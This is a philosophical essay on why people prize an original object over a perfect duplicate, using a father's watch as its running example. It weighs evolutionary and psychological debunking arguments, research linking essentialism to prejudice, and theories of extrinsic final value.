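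As with the remade painting *Dawn*, deciding which boat is the original isn't the same as deciding which is worth more. John had also promised to lend Drifter to friends for an outing, which may have nudged people towards the boat in regular use. But the two boats share a design, so respondents mostly had to choose based on the boats' histories. One boat has been John's for thirty years, and the other contains the wood he began with. The Nasa and the Italians disagreed about which part of a boat's history makes it the original, but neither answer implies that history is irrelevant.

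### From variation to bias

Someone might still argue that if originals really were more valuable, people everywhere would recognise this to about the same degree. On this view, since Americans and Indians differ widely over the sweater, Americans must be projecting the extra value onto it.

This argument has some force against one position, that the sweater has a fixed extra value that everybody should weigh equally. A defender of that position could say that the Indians are missing something, but he would need a reason beyond the disagreement itself to think that they are in error and not the Americans. Careless thinking doesn't seem to produce the disagreement either, at least in the case of the boats. Among people who scored lowest on a short test of reflective thinking, 76% chose the repaired boat, compared with 58% of the highest scorers, so the more reflective people were more evenly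 split.

The argument has almost no force against other positions, because plenty of things vary without anybody being mistaken. Some families bury their dead and others cremate them, and nobody concludes that one group has made an error. What people love varies even more. Perhaps nobody outside her family would pay extra for the watch that the woman's father wore. If her refusal is a basic preference, or if the watch matters because of its special relation to her, she should expect other people to be indifferent to it.

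Even if everyone preferred originals, that wouldn't show the preference is sound. Meyer and colleagues found people in two very different countries who expected a donor's heart to change the recipient's character, an expectation with no medical support. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a bias that arises in widely varying environments.

Variation is more useful as a clue to what causes a preference. The Psychologist mentions that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, don't show the endowment effect, possibly because they have so few possessions. That would make the effect a product of circumstances, though it wouldn't settle whether people in those circumstances are wrong to feel it. It would also help to know which Americans place the largest premium on the sweater. If they are the ones who think that some of Kennedy is still in the wool, a false belief probably explains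 much of the premium. If they are the ones who admire him, whatever they think about the wool, the premium looks more like affection. Comparing the two countries can't separate these explanations, since Americans and Indians may differ in both belief and admiration.

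## Does explaining where the preference came from discredit it?

Suppose a psychologist discovers that the woman wants the watch her father wore because of a mental habit that has nothing to do with fathers or watches. She may feel that this discredits her preference. Philosophers call the reasoning behind that feeling a debunking argument, an argument that an attitude loses its support once we know its cause. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds such arguments in disputes about religion, colour, free will, mathematics and ordinary objects. Each argument goes from a premise about what explains our mental states to a negative verdict on them.

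### The form of the argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives debunking arguments two premises. The causal premise is that X explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that X is "off track", meaning it doesn't track the truth on that question. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. For example, a man who believes a painting is a Vermeer because of a coin toss should drop the belief once he remembers the toss. The painting could still be a Vermeer, because a debunking argument removes the support for a belief without showing that it is false.

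The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. Perhaps Einstein would never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no objection to relativity. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track cause leave no room for anything that does track the truth. He also discusses the suggestion that Marx got his views on alienation from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if Marx did, he might then have looked for good reasons and kept the views because of them. The woman may have first clung to the watch out of some childish feeling, but she may now keep it because of what she remembers about her father.

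Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the best-known evolutionary version. Her target is realism about value, the view that some things are valuable whatever attitudes anyone takes to them. She argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value, and asks realists how that influence relates to the truth about value. If they say there is no relation, she argues, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, because our values would be correct only by luck.

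Realists can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was really valuable. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis and that there is a better one. Ancestors who cared about their children fed and protected them, and so left more descendants. That explains why we care about our children, and adding that children really are valuable explains nothing further.

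### Two explanations for wanting the original

An evolutionary debunker could argue that our ancestors did better if they kept track of particular individuals. A mother who fed whichever infant looked most like hers would often have fed somebody else's, and people could make the same mistake with mates. It was also useful to tell spears apart, because one that had survived a season's hunting was less likely to have a hidden crack than a similar, untested one. In each case, history was a guide to something nobody could see, so it was useful to care about history without asking why. None of these ancestors ever met a perfect duplicate. On this view, we still have their habit, and it misfires on paintings and keepsakes, whose history no longer predicts anything useful.

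The psychological explanation relies on a more general habit, which the psychologists Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon call the inherence heuristic. In *The inherence heuristic*, they propose that people explain the patterns they notice mostly by the built-in features of the things involved. If you wonder why people drink orange juice at breakfast, you quickly search your memory and first recall what you know about orange juice, such as its refreshing smell. You might then decide that the smell helps people wake up, and accept this because nothing better has occurred to you. You have replaced the hard question of what explains the pattern with the easier one of which built-in features explain it. But according to Cimpian and Salomon, orange juice became a breakfast drink largely because Californian fruit growers had too many oranges in the early 1900s and advertised heavily.

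They think essentialism grows out of this habit in the first few years of life. The watch might be a similar case. The woman notices that one watch moves her and that others, however similar, don't. When she wonders why, the watch itself is the first thing that comes to mind, so she concludes that there must be something in it. She would have reached that conclusion whether or not anything was there, so the process that led her to it doesn't track the truth.

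### Are these explanations true?

The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but it has little direct support. Street calls her own evolutionary claims speculations, says she is sceptical of the details, and warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Her examples are also much easier to explain by evolution than attachment to keepsakes is. Wanting to survive and favouring one's own children have obvious benefits for reproduction, and chimpanzees seem to have similar tendencies. Three-year-olds already prefer their own old toys, which is consistent with an evolved habit but also with many other explanations.

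The argument also has a gap, because tracking an individual is not the same as valuing it. The children with the two Winnie-the-Pooh dolls could tell them apart by their pasts without liking either one better. A debunker has to explain why our ancestors would have come to care about particular objects for their own sake, when remembering which spear was reliable would have been enough.

Rozin's suggestion that feelings about contagion are left over from a defence against disease has a different problem. An instinct for avoiding germs should make people stay away from a used cup, whoever used it. But in the Boston Review forum, Hood gives the last polystyrene cup Elvis Presley drank from as an example of an object people covet.

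An inherited habit does not explain why Americans put a much larger premium on a celebrity's sweater than Indians do. The debunker can reply that evolution supplied a general tendency and culture produced the difference. Street makes a similar claim about values in general. She thinks selection acted directly on basic tendencies, such as an urge to protect one's young, and only indirectly on the considered judgements people now make. But the more of the preference culture explains, the more the debunker still has to show, because the cultural influence might track what is valuable even if the evolved tendency does not.

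Hopster (2018) argues in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* that the evolutionary details are important to debunking arguments, though some philosophers think they hardly matter. He is discussing morality as a whole, where debunkers can at least point to widely shared judgements about survival and children. The details matter even more for originals, because it isn't clear that a single tendency explains why people value original blankets, bronzes and moon rocks.

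The inherence heuristic has more evidence behind it, but it doesn't explain why people value an object's history. Cimpian and Salomon don't count history among an object's inherent features, and they expect people to overlook it because past events come to mind less easily than present qualities. A woman who wants the watch because her father wore it is thinking of its history, so in that respect she has avoided the error. Cimpian and Salomon also expect the heuristic to influence explanations of broad patterns more than explanations of single events, whose causes people have often seen for themselves. The woman's preference concerns a single watch, and she knows what happened to it.

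So the heuristic reasonably explains the belief that something of her father is in the watch, but it doesn't explain an attachment to the watch's past well. It may not fully explain the belief either. Gelman concludes in *Artifacts and Essentialism* that essentialism may come from general ways of thinking rather than a special way of thinking about living things. That fits the idea of a by-product, but many general ways of thinking could have produced it.

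Cimpian and Salomon also predict that adults will rely on the heuristic less than children do, and that more open-minded thinkers will rely on it less than others. If the heuristic caused the preference for originals, the preference should tend to weaken with age. Adults still show a strong one for paintings and sweaters, but the studies of children and adults asked such different questions that we can't infer a trend with age from them.

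### A preference has no truth to track

Suppose that both explanations are correct anyway. They may still discredit less than the debunker hopes.

Comparing the two watches is enough to rule out a physical residue that only the original has, so we don't need a debunking argument that traces the woman's belief to an unreliable habit. But perhaps she thinks that what her father left in the watch isn't physical. Then no comparison could refute her, and her only evidence is a strong feeling that something is there. Kahane thinks the cause of a belief matters most in cases like this, where the belief rests on intuition and there are no further reasons to examine. If the inherence heuristic would have given her that feeling whether or not anything was there, she has no reason left to think it is right.

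A basic preference, such as a liking for the sea, can't be true or false. The liking might come from childhood holidays or from distant ancestors who ate shellfish. Neither cause tracks any truth about the sea, but that doesn't discredit the liking. If the woman simply wants the watch her father wore, the epistemic premise is true of her preference only trivially, as it is of every preference.

A debunker might reply that a preference's origins can still discredit it. If a jeweller had hypnotised the woman into wanting the watch, she would probably want to be rid of the desire when she found out. But she would want this because she objects to being hypnotised, which is another of her attitudes, and she may not object to having evolved.

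Street's own view of value supports this reply. She is an antirealist who thinks that what is valuable depends on our attitudes, "however we originally came to have them". People can still be mistaken about value. On one version of her view, a man who thinks that members of some other group deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that judgement wouldn't survive scrutiny in the light of his other judgements. By the same standard, the woman would be mistaken if her attachment to the watch clashed with the rest of what she cares about, but an evolutionary explanation doesn't show that it does. Kahane agrees that evolutionary debunking arguments about value presuppose evaluative truths independent of our attitudes. If there are no such truths, our evolved attitudes can't have failed to match them.

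Derek Parfit went further and held that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is neutral, with one exception. If someone argues that an attitude must be justified because we all have it, the explanation undermines that argument, since we would all have the attitude even if it weren't justified. So a defender of originals can't get much support from how common the preference is. Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little, because a debunking argument can also undermine a person's belief that her attitude is justified, especially if that belief rests only on intuition. The woman who just wants the watch may have no such belief. But if she thinks the watch deserves her attachment, and that her brother is missing something because he doesn't share it, the argument could undermine that belief.

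### Love for a particular child

Suppose the stranger offered to swap the woman's daughter for a perfect duplicate who tells the same jokes, has the same temper and seems to have the same memories. The woman would refuse at any price, and hardly anyone would call her refusal a bias.

But the evolutionary explanation of parental love is far better than the evolutionary explanation of attachment to watches. Street lists the judgement that we owe more to our own children than to strangers among those that selection helps to explain. Kahane says that if any evolutionary debunking argument succeeds, the one against our special concern for people close to us must. So if the evolutionary argument discredits the woman's attachment to the watch, it ought to discredit her attachment to her daughter first.

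The debunker might try to separate the two cases by saying that a daughter has feelings and interests, whereas a watch has none. That is a good reason to treat her well, but the duplicate daughter has exactly the same feelings and interests. He might also say that the mother and the original daughter have spent years together, while the duplicate only seems to remember those years. That is a real difference, but it is one of history, and he has been arguing that a difference in history with no present trace shouldn't matter.

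Alternatively, he can coherently accept that love for a particular child has no justification either. Chappell, who thinks that attachment distorts our preferences in fortunate ways, accepts something close to this. Kahane points out that disliking an argument's conclusion is not a reason to reject its premises. A mother could answer that she is more certain she is right to love this child than she is of any claim about how natural selection relates to value. Kahane considers this kind of answer and notes that the feeling of certainty might have a debunking explanation too. Here neither side can persuade the other by argument alone. But people who call the preference for an original watch a mistake seldom mean to say the same about love for a daughter, and if they rely on the evolutionary version of the argument, they have no obvious way to avoid it.

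The psychological version avoids this objection. The inherence heuristic might lead a mother to bad theories about why her daughter is shy, but it isn't why she loves her daughter. But the argument now discredits only a belief about what is in the watch, not the woman's attachment to it.

### Debunking some values and keeping others

Philosophers who use these arguments usually want to discredit some values and not others. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, for example, argue that we recoil from pushing one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five because our ancestors lived with face-to-face violence for a very long time. Diverting the trolley remotely also kills one person but doesn't trigger the same response. Singer says it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing someone was possible a million years ago. Much of the example's force comes from that claim, which is itself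 a judgement about what matters. Someone who says it can't matter who wore a watch is making the same sort of judgement.

Kahane calls this selective use of evolutionary debunking precarious. Someone who thinks the two watches are interchangeable probably cares about something, perhaps pleasure and usefulness, but there is also an obvious evolutionary explanation for why we think pleasure is good and pain bad. Singer hopes that impartial concern for everyone escapes debunking, since selection would favour concern for kin and not for strangers. Kahane replies with the example of a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his own grass is nothing special, and that if he counts any he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting blades of grass is pointless, counting more of them is pointless too. Reasoning from a discredited concern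 for one's own family to concern for everyone has the same problem.

Debunking explanations can also apply to both sides of a dispute. Perhaps the brother treats watches as interchangeable because he grew up buying factory-made goods, and a habit formed that way is no guide to what matters. This explanation is a guess, as was the one about the spears.

Other causal explanations make a belief more credible. A good explanation of why a man believes there is a step in front of him will include the step. Some realists hope to explain our values in the same way. Street quotes Parfit's suggestion that natural selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. She thinks the suggestion fails for values because her rival explanation is simpler, clearer and more informative. But this kind of explanation works well for beliefs about which individual is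 which, since an ancestor who mistook another infant for her own tended to leave fewer descendants. If the evolutionary story about originals is right, it gives the woman some reason to trust her ability to keep track of particular things, but not her view of what they are worth.

*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes a broader defence of values, arguing that if there are good reasons in ethics, and if recognising them has helped to produce some of our beliefs, then a purely scientific account of those beliefs will be incomplete, as it would be for competent beliefs about mathematics. Debunkers will say that they doubt both conditions. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid this stalemate by arguing that Street's dilemma gives realists no new reason to worry, whether a certain claim about value is true or false. If the claim is true, realists can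 safely accept that selection wasn't tracking value, and if it is false, they can safely accept the dilemma's other side.

The first half of this reply might apply to the watch as follows. If it really is good to care about the belongings of people we have loved, then an evolved tendency to care about them led us to the right attitude, whatever caused the tendency. This is little help to somebody who wants to know *whether* it is good to care about them, but it does show that the evolutionary explanation can't settle the question by itself.

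### Contact with the artist

Liao and colleagues doubt that the idea that touch leaves something behind plainly leads people astray when they judge art. This might seem to be the debunker's strongest case, because psychologists attribute the idea to magical thinking. But Liao and colleagues start from the dominant view in the philosophy of art, that an artist's intentions and achievements, and the setting in which a work was made, are relevant to how good it is. If that is right, a fact about a work's past can be relevant even if nobody can see it in the work.

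The philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer argues that experiencing an object as genuine is a distinct aesthetic experience, rooted in the sense of touch, and that valuing it isn't irrational. What a person knows about an object may change how it feels to be near it. The feeling may also resemble emotions that don't transfer to a substitute, as love for one person doesn't transfer to someone just like them. Neither explanation requires the object to carry any residue of its past.

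This defends the feeling but doesn't support the belief, and a visitor who thinks that some of Grayson Perry is literally in the wool is still wrong. The tapestry surveys don't help either, since Liao and colleagues say that they don't bear on whether valuing authenticity is rational. They do say that anyone who calls the effect of contact irrational has to explain it, or explain it away. That demand is fair, but debunkers have at least tried to meet it. Korsmeyer's account also has a problem, because if a person's beliefs about an object shape how it feels, the feeling is not independent evidence for those beliefs.

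### What the woman should do with the explanation

The debunking argument is strongest if the woman's refusal rests on a false belief. If she thinks that something of her father is in the watch, learning about the inherence heuristic should make her doubt it, even if it is something no instrument could detect. If that belief added $100 to her price, she has reason to lower the price by $100.

On the processing-error reading, she already knows there is nothing in the watch, so the argument doesn't undermine any belief she holds. It might stop her from taking her reluctance as a sign that something is there, but she may still think the reluctance is harmless. The argument explains why she has it but doesn't give her a reason to reject it.

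The debunking argument doesn't apply to a woman's basic preference for the watch her father wore, whatever caused the preference. But if she believes that the watch has real value because of its past, the argument should make her somewhat less confident. How much less depends on how good the causal explanation is, and for keepsakes it is not very good. Kahane suggests that where evolution has only partly shaped our evaluative beliefs, the justification for each should fall in proportion to evolution's influence on it. On that basis, her belief that the watch is valuable may be better justified than her belief that she should put her own daughter before other people's.

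## Does the link between essentialism and prejudice count against it?

A critic who can't discredit the preference for originals by its cause may do better to look at the other effects of the same habit of mind. Suppose the woman with her father's watch has a neighbour who thinks that immigrants are dishonest by nature. He believes that something hidden inside people makes them what they are, and she may believe something similar about the watch. His belief is false and leads him to treat people badly. If her attachment comes from the same habit, perhaps she should trust it no more than she trusts his opinion of immigrants.

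The argument is that social essentialism, or essentialist thinking about human groups such as races or genders, is false and makes people prejudiced, and that people who value originals are thinking in the same way. Hardly anyone who studies the subject disputes that essentialism about race is false. Psychologists have studied for decades whether social essentialism causes prejudice, with mixed results, but they have barely studied whether people who value originals are thinking in the same way.

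### From surveys to experiments

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1950s that prejudice rests partly on seeing groups as natural divisions of humanity, each with its own inherent character. In *Essentialism promotes children's inter-ethnic bias*, Diesendruck and Menahem list many later studies that support this view, including work by Nick Haslam and colleagues. In these studies, adults who essentialized a group more also tended to stereotype it more or like it less. Brock Bastian and Haslam reported such a link with stereotypes in 2006.

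The pattern had exceptions from early on. Also in 2006, Haslam and Sheri Levy found that people who thought homosexuality was biologically fixed tended to be less hostile to gay people. A correlation also doesn't show which attitude comes first. Pauker (2017) describes race essentialism and support for racial hierarchies as reinforcing each other. People who believe racial differences are natural may see racial inequalities as natural too, and people who already like the inequalities have a motive to believe the differences are natural.

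To find out which comes first, researchers have to change people's essentialist beliefs and see whether their prejudice changes. Mandalaywala, Amodio and Rhodes (2018), in *Essentialism Promotes Racial Prejudice by Increasing Endorsement of Social Hierarchies*, did this in two of three studies (621 participants in all). When they strengthened people's essentialist beliefs, both Black and White participants became more accepting of social hierarchy, and those who accepted it more had more negative attitudes towards Black people. The experiments are fairly good evidence that essentialism increases acceptance of hierarchy, but weaker evidence that this acceptance increases prejudice, because the researchers only measured it rather than changing it directly.

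In BOLD's *How child essentialism contributes to prejudice*, Marjorie Rhodes writes that the researchers had expected essentialism to exaggerate the differences between one's own group and others. White people who essentialized race would then have disliked Black people more, and Black people who did so would have disliked White people more. Instead, essentialism went with anti-Black attitudes in adults of both races. Rhodes concludes that it works by changing how people think about social inequality. This is a problem for the critic, because the mechanism needs an existing inequality between people for the supposed essence to justify, and the woman's feelings about the watch don't justify anybody's position in society.

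### Children who share less

Experiments with children often use an invented group that nobody can have prior opinions about. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, a February 2025 review by Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, describes the usual method. Children look through a picture book about people called Zarpies. Some hear sentences about the whole group, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others hear only about "this Zarpie". Those who hear about the whole group are more likely to think that Zarpies are born with their habits and can't change them. The effect lasts at least several days and also appears in adults.

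In *How does social essentialism affect the development of inter-group relations?* (2018), Rhodes and other colleagues report three studies with 127 children aged four and a half to six. They led some of the children to essentialize a new group. These children shared fewer resources with the group's members but did not dislike them. The researchers conclude that essentialism harms some parts of relations between groups without leading directly to prejudice. This is only partly reassuring, since a child who gets fewer stickers because of her group has been treated unfairly even if no one dislikes her.

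The evidence on children's views about race is less clear. Rhodes reports that essentialism was associated with anti-Black attitudes in Black children but was unrelated to White children's attitudes. An earlier conference paper, *Racial Essentialism is Associated with Prejudice Towards Blacks*, reported a link in White five- and six-year-olds. Young children may not be very essentialist about race. In *The Nature and Consequences of Essentialist Beliefs About Race in Early Childhood*, Mandalaywala, Ranger-Murdock and colleagues (2019) found that 203 children, aged about five and a half on average, believed only that skin colour is inherited and stable, which is more or less true.

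### Belief changes and bias doesn't

The most direct challenge to the first link comes from *Biological Essentialism Correlates With (But Doesn’t Cause?) Intergroup Bias* (Bailey and Knobe, 2023). April Bailey and Joshua Knobe expected biological essentialism to increase bias, and wanted to find out whether believing that a group shares deep values would do the same. Among their 1,903 participants, people with stronger essentialist beliefs again stereotyped more. The experiments changed how essentialist people were, but there was no evidence that this changed their stereotyping, their prejudice or how much they emphasised the group. Because their original question assumed that effect, they wrote about not finding it instead.

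Bailey and Knobe (2021 preprint) pooled their own studies and found a small but consistent link between essentialism and stereotyping. In the pooled results for prejudice, however, people with stronger biological essentialist beliefs felt slightly less negative about the group. They suggest that prejudice may lead to essentialism, or that a third factor may produce both.

These results don't show that essentialism is harmless. A short experiment may change how people answer questions about essences without changing attitudes they have held for years. Essentialism may also do harm mainly where there is an inequality to excuse, as with race in the United States. That would fit the 2018 experiments, but nobody has shown that it explains why the two sets of results differ. Still, the first step in the critic's argument requires essentialism to cause prejudice, and the evidence for that is much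 weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated.

### Some essentialist beliefs go with less prejudice

"Essentialism" covers several beliefs, and not all of them are associated with prejudice. *New research reveals the double-edged effects of essentialist beliefs on political bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes six studies of Democrats and Republicans by Crystal Hoyt and two colleagues, with 2,231 participants. Some questions measured whether participants thought political views were fixed, for example whether they agreed that "Your political orientation is something that you can't change." Others measured whether they thought the two parties consisted of fundamentally different kinds of people. Participants who held one belief tended to hold the other, but those who thought views were fixed blamed their opponents less for them and were less prejudiced, while those who thought the parties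 were different kinds of people blamed their opponents more and were more prejudiced.

Hoyt's team also gave some participants an article about the genetics of political views, and others one about values that the parties share. Each article changed its target belief, and that change was associated with less prejudice. However, Dolan describes these effects on prejudice as indirect, so the step from belief to prejudice again relies on a correlation, and that step failed in Bailey and Knobe's experiments. One of the measures is also close to a measure of prejudice, because agreeing that somebody's party "tells us a lot about that person's character" is close to stereotyping them.

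Some essentialist beliefs go with less hostility, perhaps because they reduce blame. Bailey, Knobe and Newman (2021) led some participants to think that members of a group shared a biology, and others to think that they shared values. Both beliefs made participants more willing to generalise from some members to the rest, but only the belief in shared biology made them blame members less for doing wrong, presumably because people can't help their biology.

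The essentialist belief that seems to contribute to prejudice is that a group's inner nature determines how its members behave. *When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority* distinguishes this from the belief that biology determines a group's bodily features. The study examined Black participants' beliefs about White people, reversing the usual direction of such research. Participants accepted the belief about bodies more than the belief about behaviour, but only the belief about behaviour predicted prejudice.

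This distinction also divides people who value originals. Some people in the transplant studies expected a murderer's heart, or even a second-hand pacemaker, to change their character. That is quite like the belief about behaviour, since they think a hidden nature passes from one body to another and makes its new owner act differently. The woman may value her father's watch without expecting that wearing it will make her act like him.

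### Do people who essentialize groups prize originals more?

No study seems to have measured, in the same people, both how strongly they essentialize groups and how much more they would pay for an original than for its duplicate. Nor does any study seem to have reduced one and checked whether the other fell. The second link therefore rests on a resemblance between these two kinds of thinking and on some evidence about a third kind.

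The third is belief in a "true self", an unchanging core that makes someone the person they are. In *Why Do People Believe in a "True Self"?*, Christy, Schlegel and Cimpian report eight studies, with 2,974 participants, on whether believing that Aunt Jo has a fundamental "Aunt Jo-ness" involves the same way of thinking as believing that all cats share a "cat-ness". People described the true self much as they describe the essence of a kind, as natural, unchanging and clearly different from one individual to the next. Those who believed in it more strongly were also more likely to think that girls are a fundamentally distinct kind of person.

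The researchers then gave participants invented newspaper articles. Christy gives the example of one claiming that people in every period and culture have recognised men and women as fundamentally distinct. Its readers believed more strongly that they themselves had an essential core than readers of an article claiming that ideas of gender have changed a great deal. This experiment is the best evidence that thinking about kinds and thinking about individuals have a common source. But there may be a simpler explanation. A woman who has just read that women are deeply different from men has a reason to think that being a woman is part of her own core, and she may draw that conclusion without becoming more essentialist in general.

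Beliefs about the true self are also very different from preferences about objects such as watches. Participants reported what they believed about people and were not asked what they would keep or pay for. Even if group essentialism correlates with belief in individual essences, and that belief correlates with valuing originals, group essentialism need not correlate with valuing originals. If each of the first two correlations were 0.3, a respectable size in psychology, the third could be anything from −0.82 to 1. A critic might reasonably guess that it is positive but small.

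The two may be less closely connected than the critic's argument requires. The comparison of Indians with Americans already suggested that believing in personal essences isn't enough to make people pay much more for originals. And according to Rhodes and colleagues, people think that tigers, girls and gold have hidden natures, but that kinds of artefact, such as hammers, don't. A carpenter who doesn't think hammers have a hidden nature can still refuse to part with the one his grandfather used.

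The research on celebrity belongings also relies on ideas that have little to do with kinds. One is the extended self. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* describes this as the suggestion that people count their friends, family, pets and possessions as part of who they are. If the woman thinks the watch was part of her father in this sense, she needs no view about fathers or watches in general.

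Psychologists could easily test the second link by having people read Christy's invented articles and then price an original and a perfect duplicate. If reading that gender categories keep changing reduced the premium people would pay for the original, that would be evidence of a shared habit. It would also help to ask them separately whether they think something of the owner remains in the object, because the articles might change that belief without changing their attachment to the object's past.

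### One thing and any member of a kind

A landlord who turns away an applicant because of her race would turn away any other member of that race for the same reason. People with this sort of prejudice treat members of a group as interchangeable. Someone who prefers an original doesn't treat even a perfect duplicate as interchangeable with it, so it would be strange if both attitudes were the same mistake.

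Attention to individuals may even work against social essentialism. The 2025 review finds that sentences about a whole group, such as "Girls are great at math", encourage children to essentialize it even when they are meant to help. Parents who used more sentences about one person, such as "This girl plays football", tended to have children who essentialized gender less. Rhodes and colleagues therefore advise adults to use specific examples when they talk to children about inequality. The evidence from parents is correlational and concerns how people talk about girls, so it shows nothing directly about keepsakes. But it does suggest that thinking about individuals and thinking about kinds can work against each other.

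Attention to circumstances is a similar case. In one task that *Verbally Highlighting Extrinsic Causes of Novel Social Disparities* describes, preschoolers heard about a baby girl raised entirely by men and said she would still grow up to play with dolls. They ignored her upbringing and assumed that her nature would determine what she liked. The proposed remedy is to point out the outside causes of differences between groups. The woman who values a watch because of what happened to it already considers something outside its inner nature.

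The critic could fairly reply that prejudice can depend on history too. Some American states once classed a person as Black because of a single distant ancestor, so two people who looked exactly alike could have different legal rights. People have also refused to share cups and swimming pools with members of groups they despised, as if touch left something behind. And in the transplant studies, people expected more change from donors unlike themselves, so ideas about contagion can depend on group differences. A person can't defend a preference simply by saying that it concerns the past.

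But the ancestry rule uses the past only to put a person into a kind. Any ancestor from the same group would have had the same effect, and officials didn't need to know anything else about him. The woman cares about her father in particular, and another man of his age and background wouldn't do. The rule also wronged people, who had a claim to equal treatment, whereas a duplicate watch has no such claim, so preferring the original isn't unfair to it.

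This second difference matters more than the first, since partiality towards individuals can also be unjust. A manager who hires his nephew over a better candidate wrongs the candidate without treating anyone as interchangeable. The woman's attachment is innocent partly because a watch is a thing. The argument from individuality shows that she isn't making the landlord's mistake, but it wouldn't excuse everything done out of attachment to a particular person.

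### What a bad record proves

If future experiments confirmed both links, the woman would know that a habit that misleads people about races is connected to her attachment. That would be a reason to examine the attachment more carefully, but it wouldn't show whether the attachment is mistaken.

The same habit has also served people well. Someone who thinks gold has a hidden nature won't accept that a lump is gold just because it is yellow and shiny, and will look for something that separates it from pyrite. Chemists eventually found that difference in the number of protons in the nucleus. Similarly, people who thought a whale's real nature might differ from its appearance were right to doubt that it was a fish. If the failures with race count against the preference for originals, these successes should count in its favour, and neither is very informative. The habit's reliability depends on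 whether the things in question have the sort of hidden nature it leads people to expect, as gold does and races don't.

Rhodes and colleagues take a harsher view, calling essentialism a bias that distorts people's understanding of the biological and social worlds. Even so, they say that its consequences can be good or bad and that it has separable parts. One part is the assumption that a category marks a real division in nature, with strict boundaries and members who are alike underneath. Another is that something inside the members, such as blood or genes, makes them what they are.

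The first strand doesn't apply to one particular watch. The second applies only if the woman thinks something of her father remains in it, and the evidence about prejudice adds little to her existing reasons to doubt that. If she simply cares that he wore the watch, the neighbour's opinion of immigrants has no bearing on her preference.

Some people will have the practical worry that prizing originals, even if harmless in itself, may keep essentialist thinking in use, so that people in a society full of relics and autographs find it easier to believe in racial essences. Someone might give up a joke for a similar reason, because it keeps a stereotype alive even though nobody in the room believes it. This argument could succeed even if the preference doesn't rest on a mistake, but it needs evidence that encouraging people to value originals makes them more essentialist about groups, and there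 doesn't seem to be any. Christy and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from beliefs about groups to beliefs about individuals. Unless someone finds such an effect, it would be hard to justify asking the woman to give up her father's watch because of its possible influence on her neighbour's opinions.

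## Can an object's history make it valuable for its own sake?

The woman may think her father's watch really is worth more than the duplicate, and that her brother is missing something if he is so willing to swap. She is right only if a thing's past can add to its value.

The philosopher G. E. Moore, writing in the early twentieth century, held that a thing's intrinsic value, as opposed to its mere usefulness, depends only on its intrinsic nature. On this view, an object's history can't affect its intrinsic value, and two things that are exactly alike must have the same amount. Nebel compares this kind of value to mass. Replacing a 3-gram object with another 3-gram object loses no mass, and replacing a good thing with an equally good one loses no good. The two watches share every intrinsic feature, so Moore would have to explain the woman's $400 as the price of something else, such as the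 comfort the watch gives her.

### Where value comes from

Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) that philosophers had merged two questions. One is whether a thing's value comes from the thing itself or from something outside it. The other is whether we value it for its own sake or for what it gets us. Once we separate them, a thing can be valuable for its own sake, or have final value, even if that value comes from something outside it. For example, a cook may choose a beautifully enamelled frying pan partly for its own sake, but only because pans have a place in a cook's life.

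Sass cites Shelly Kagan's example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may write no better than others of its time, but it seems worth keeping for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen make the same point with a dress that belonged to Princess Diana.

Those who think that only intrinsic properties can give a thing final value have two replies. One is that people want the pen as a means to feeling close to Lincoln. But a convincing fake would produce the same feeling, and people who want the pen don't want to be fooled. The other, from Michael Zimmerman, is that the valuable item isn't really the dress but the fact that the dress was Diana's. Diana is part of that fact, so the fact can be valuable in itself, which is consistent with Moore's principle. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer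 that we care about the fact only because we care about the dress. The woman doesn't need to settle this, because even if the valuable thing is the fact that she still has her father's watch, that fact would no longer be true if she accepted the swap.

Even if an object's history gives it final value, another object might be able to replace it. Nebel imagines someone who loses one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another that is just as valuable in the same way. It isn't obvious to him that this person has more to regret than if both dresses were merely useful. Similarly, a woman whose father had worn two identical watches on alternate days might not mind which one she got.

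A unique past isn't enough to make a thing precious either. Sass repeats Erich Hatala Matthes's point that a causal chain links every object to past events. Only one paper clip ever held together a particular gas bill in 1987, but that doesn't mean anyone needs to keep it. So the woman has to say why this past matters and why no other object would do. Christopher Grau uses "unique value" for the value of a thing that nothing could replace, even in theory. He concludes that it is a kind of final value that rests on extrinsic properties, which is what she would need.

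### Cohen's bias toward what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen begins with an object's existence rather than its history. He says that if you happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you wrongly treat the first as only a container for beauty.

As Chappell lays out the argument, valuable things are worth cherishing, and to cherish a thing you must have some reason to regret its destruction as such. Someone who cares only about the amount of value in the world has no such reason if something equally good replaces the thing. So we are right to favour valuable things that already exist. Cohen supports the second claim by pointing out that you can value a thing until something better comes along, but you can't decide to cherish it on those terms.

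Cohen calls this *particular value* and distinguishes it from *personal value*, which a thing has because of its relation to someone. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) cites Cohen's example of personal value, a pencil eraser that he was attached to but didn't think especially valuable. Most of what people call sentimental value is personal value. Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given, and he calls the wish to master everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane".

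The bias Cohen defends is limited, but he declines to say how good a replacement must be to outweigh it. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post recommending a draft of the essay, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others. Harry partly disagrees with him about that.

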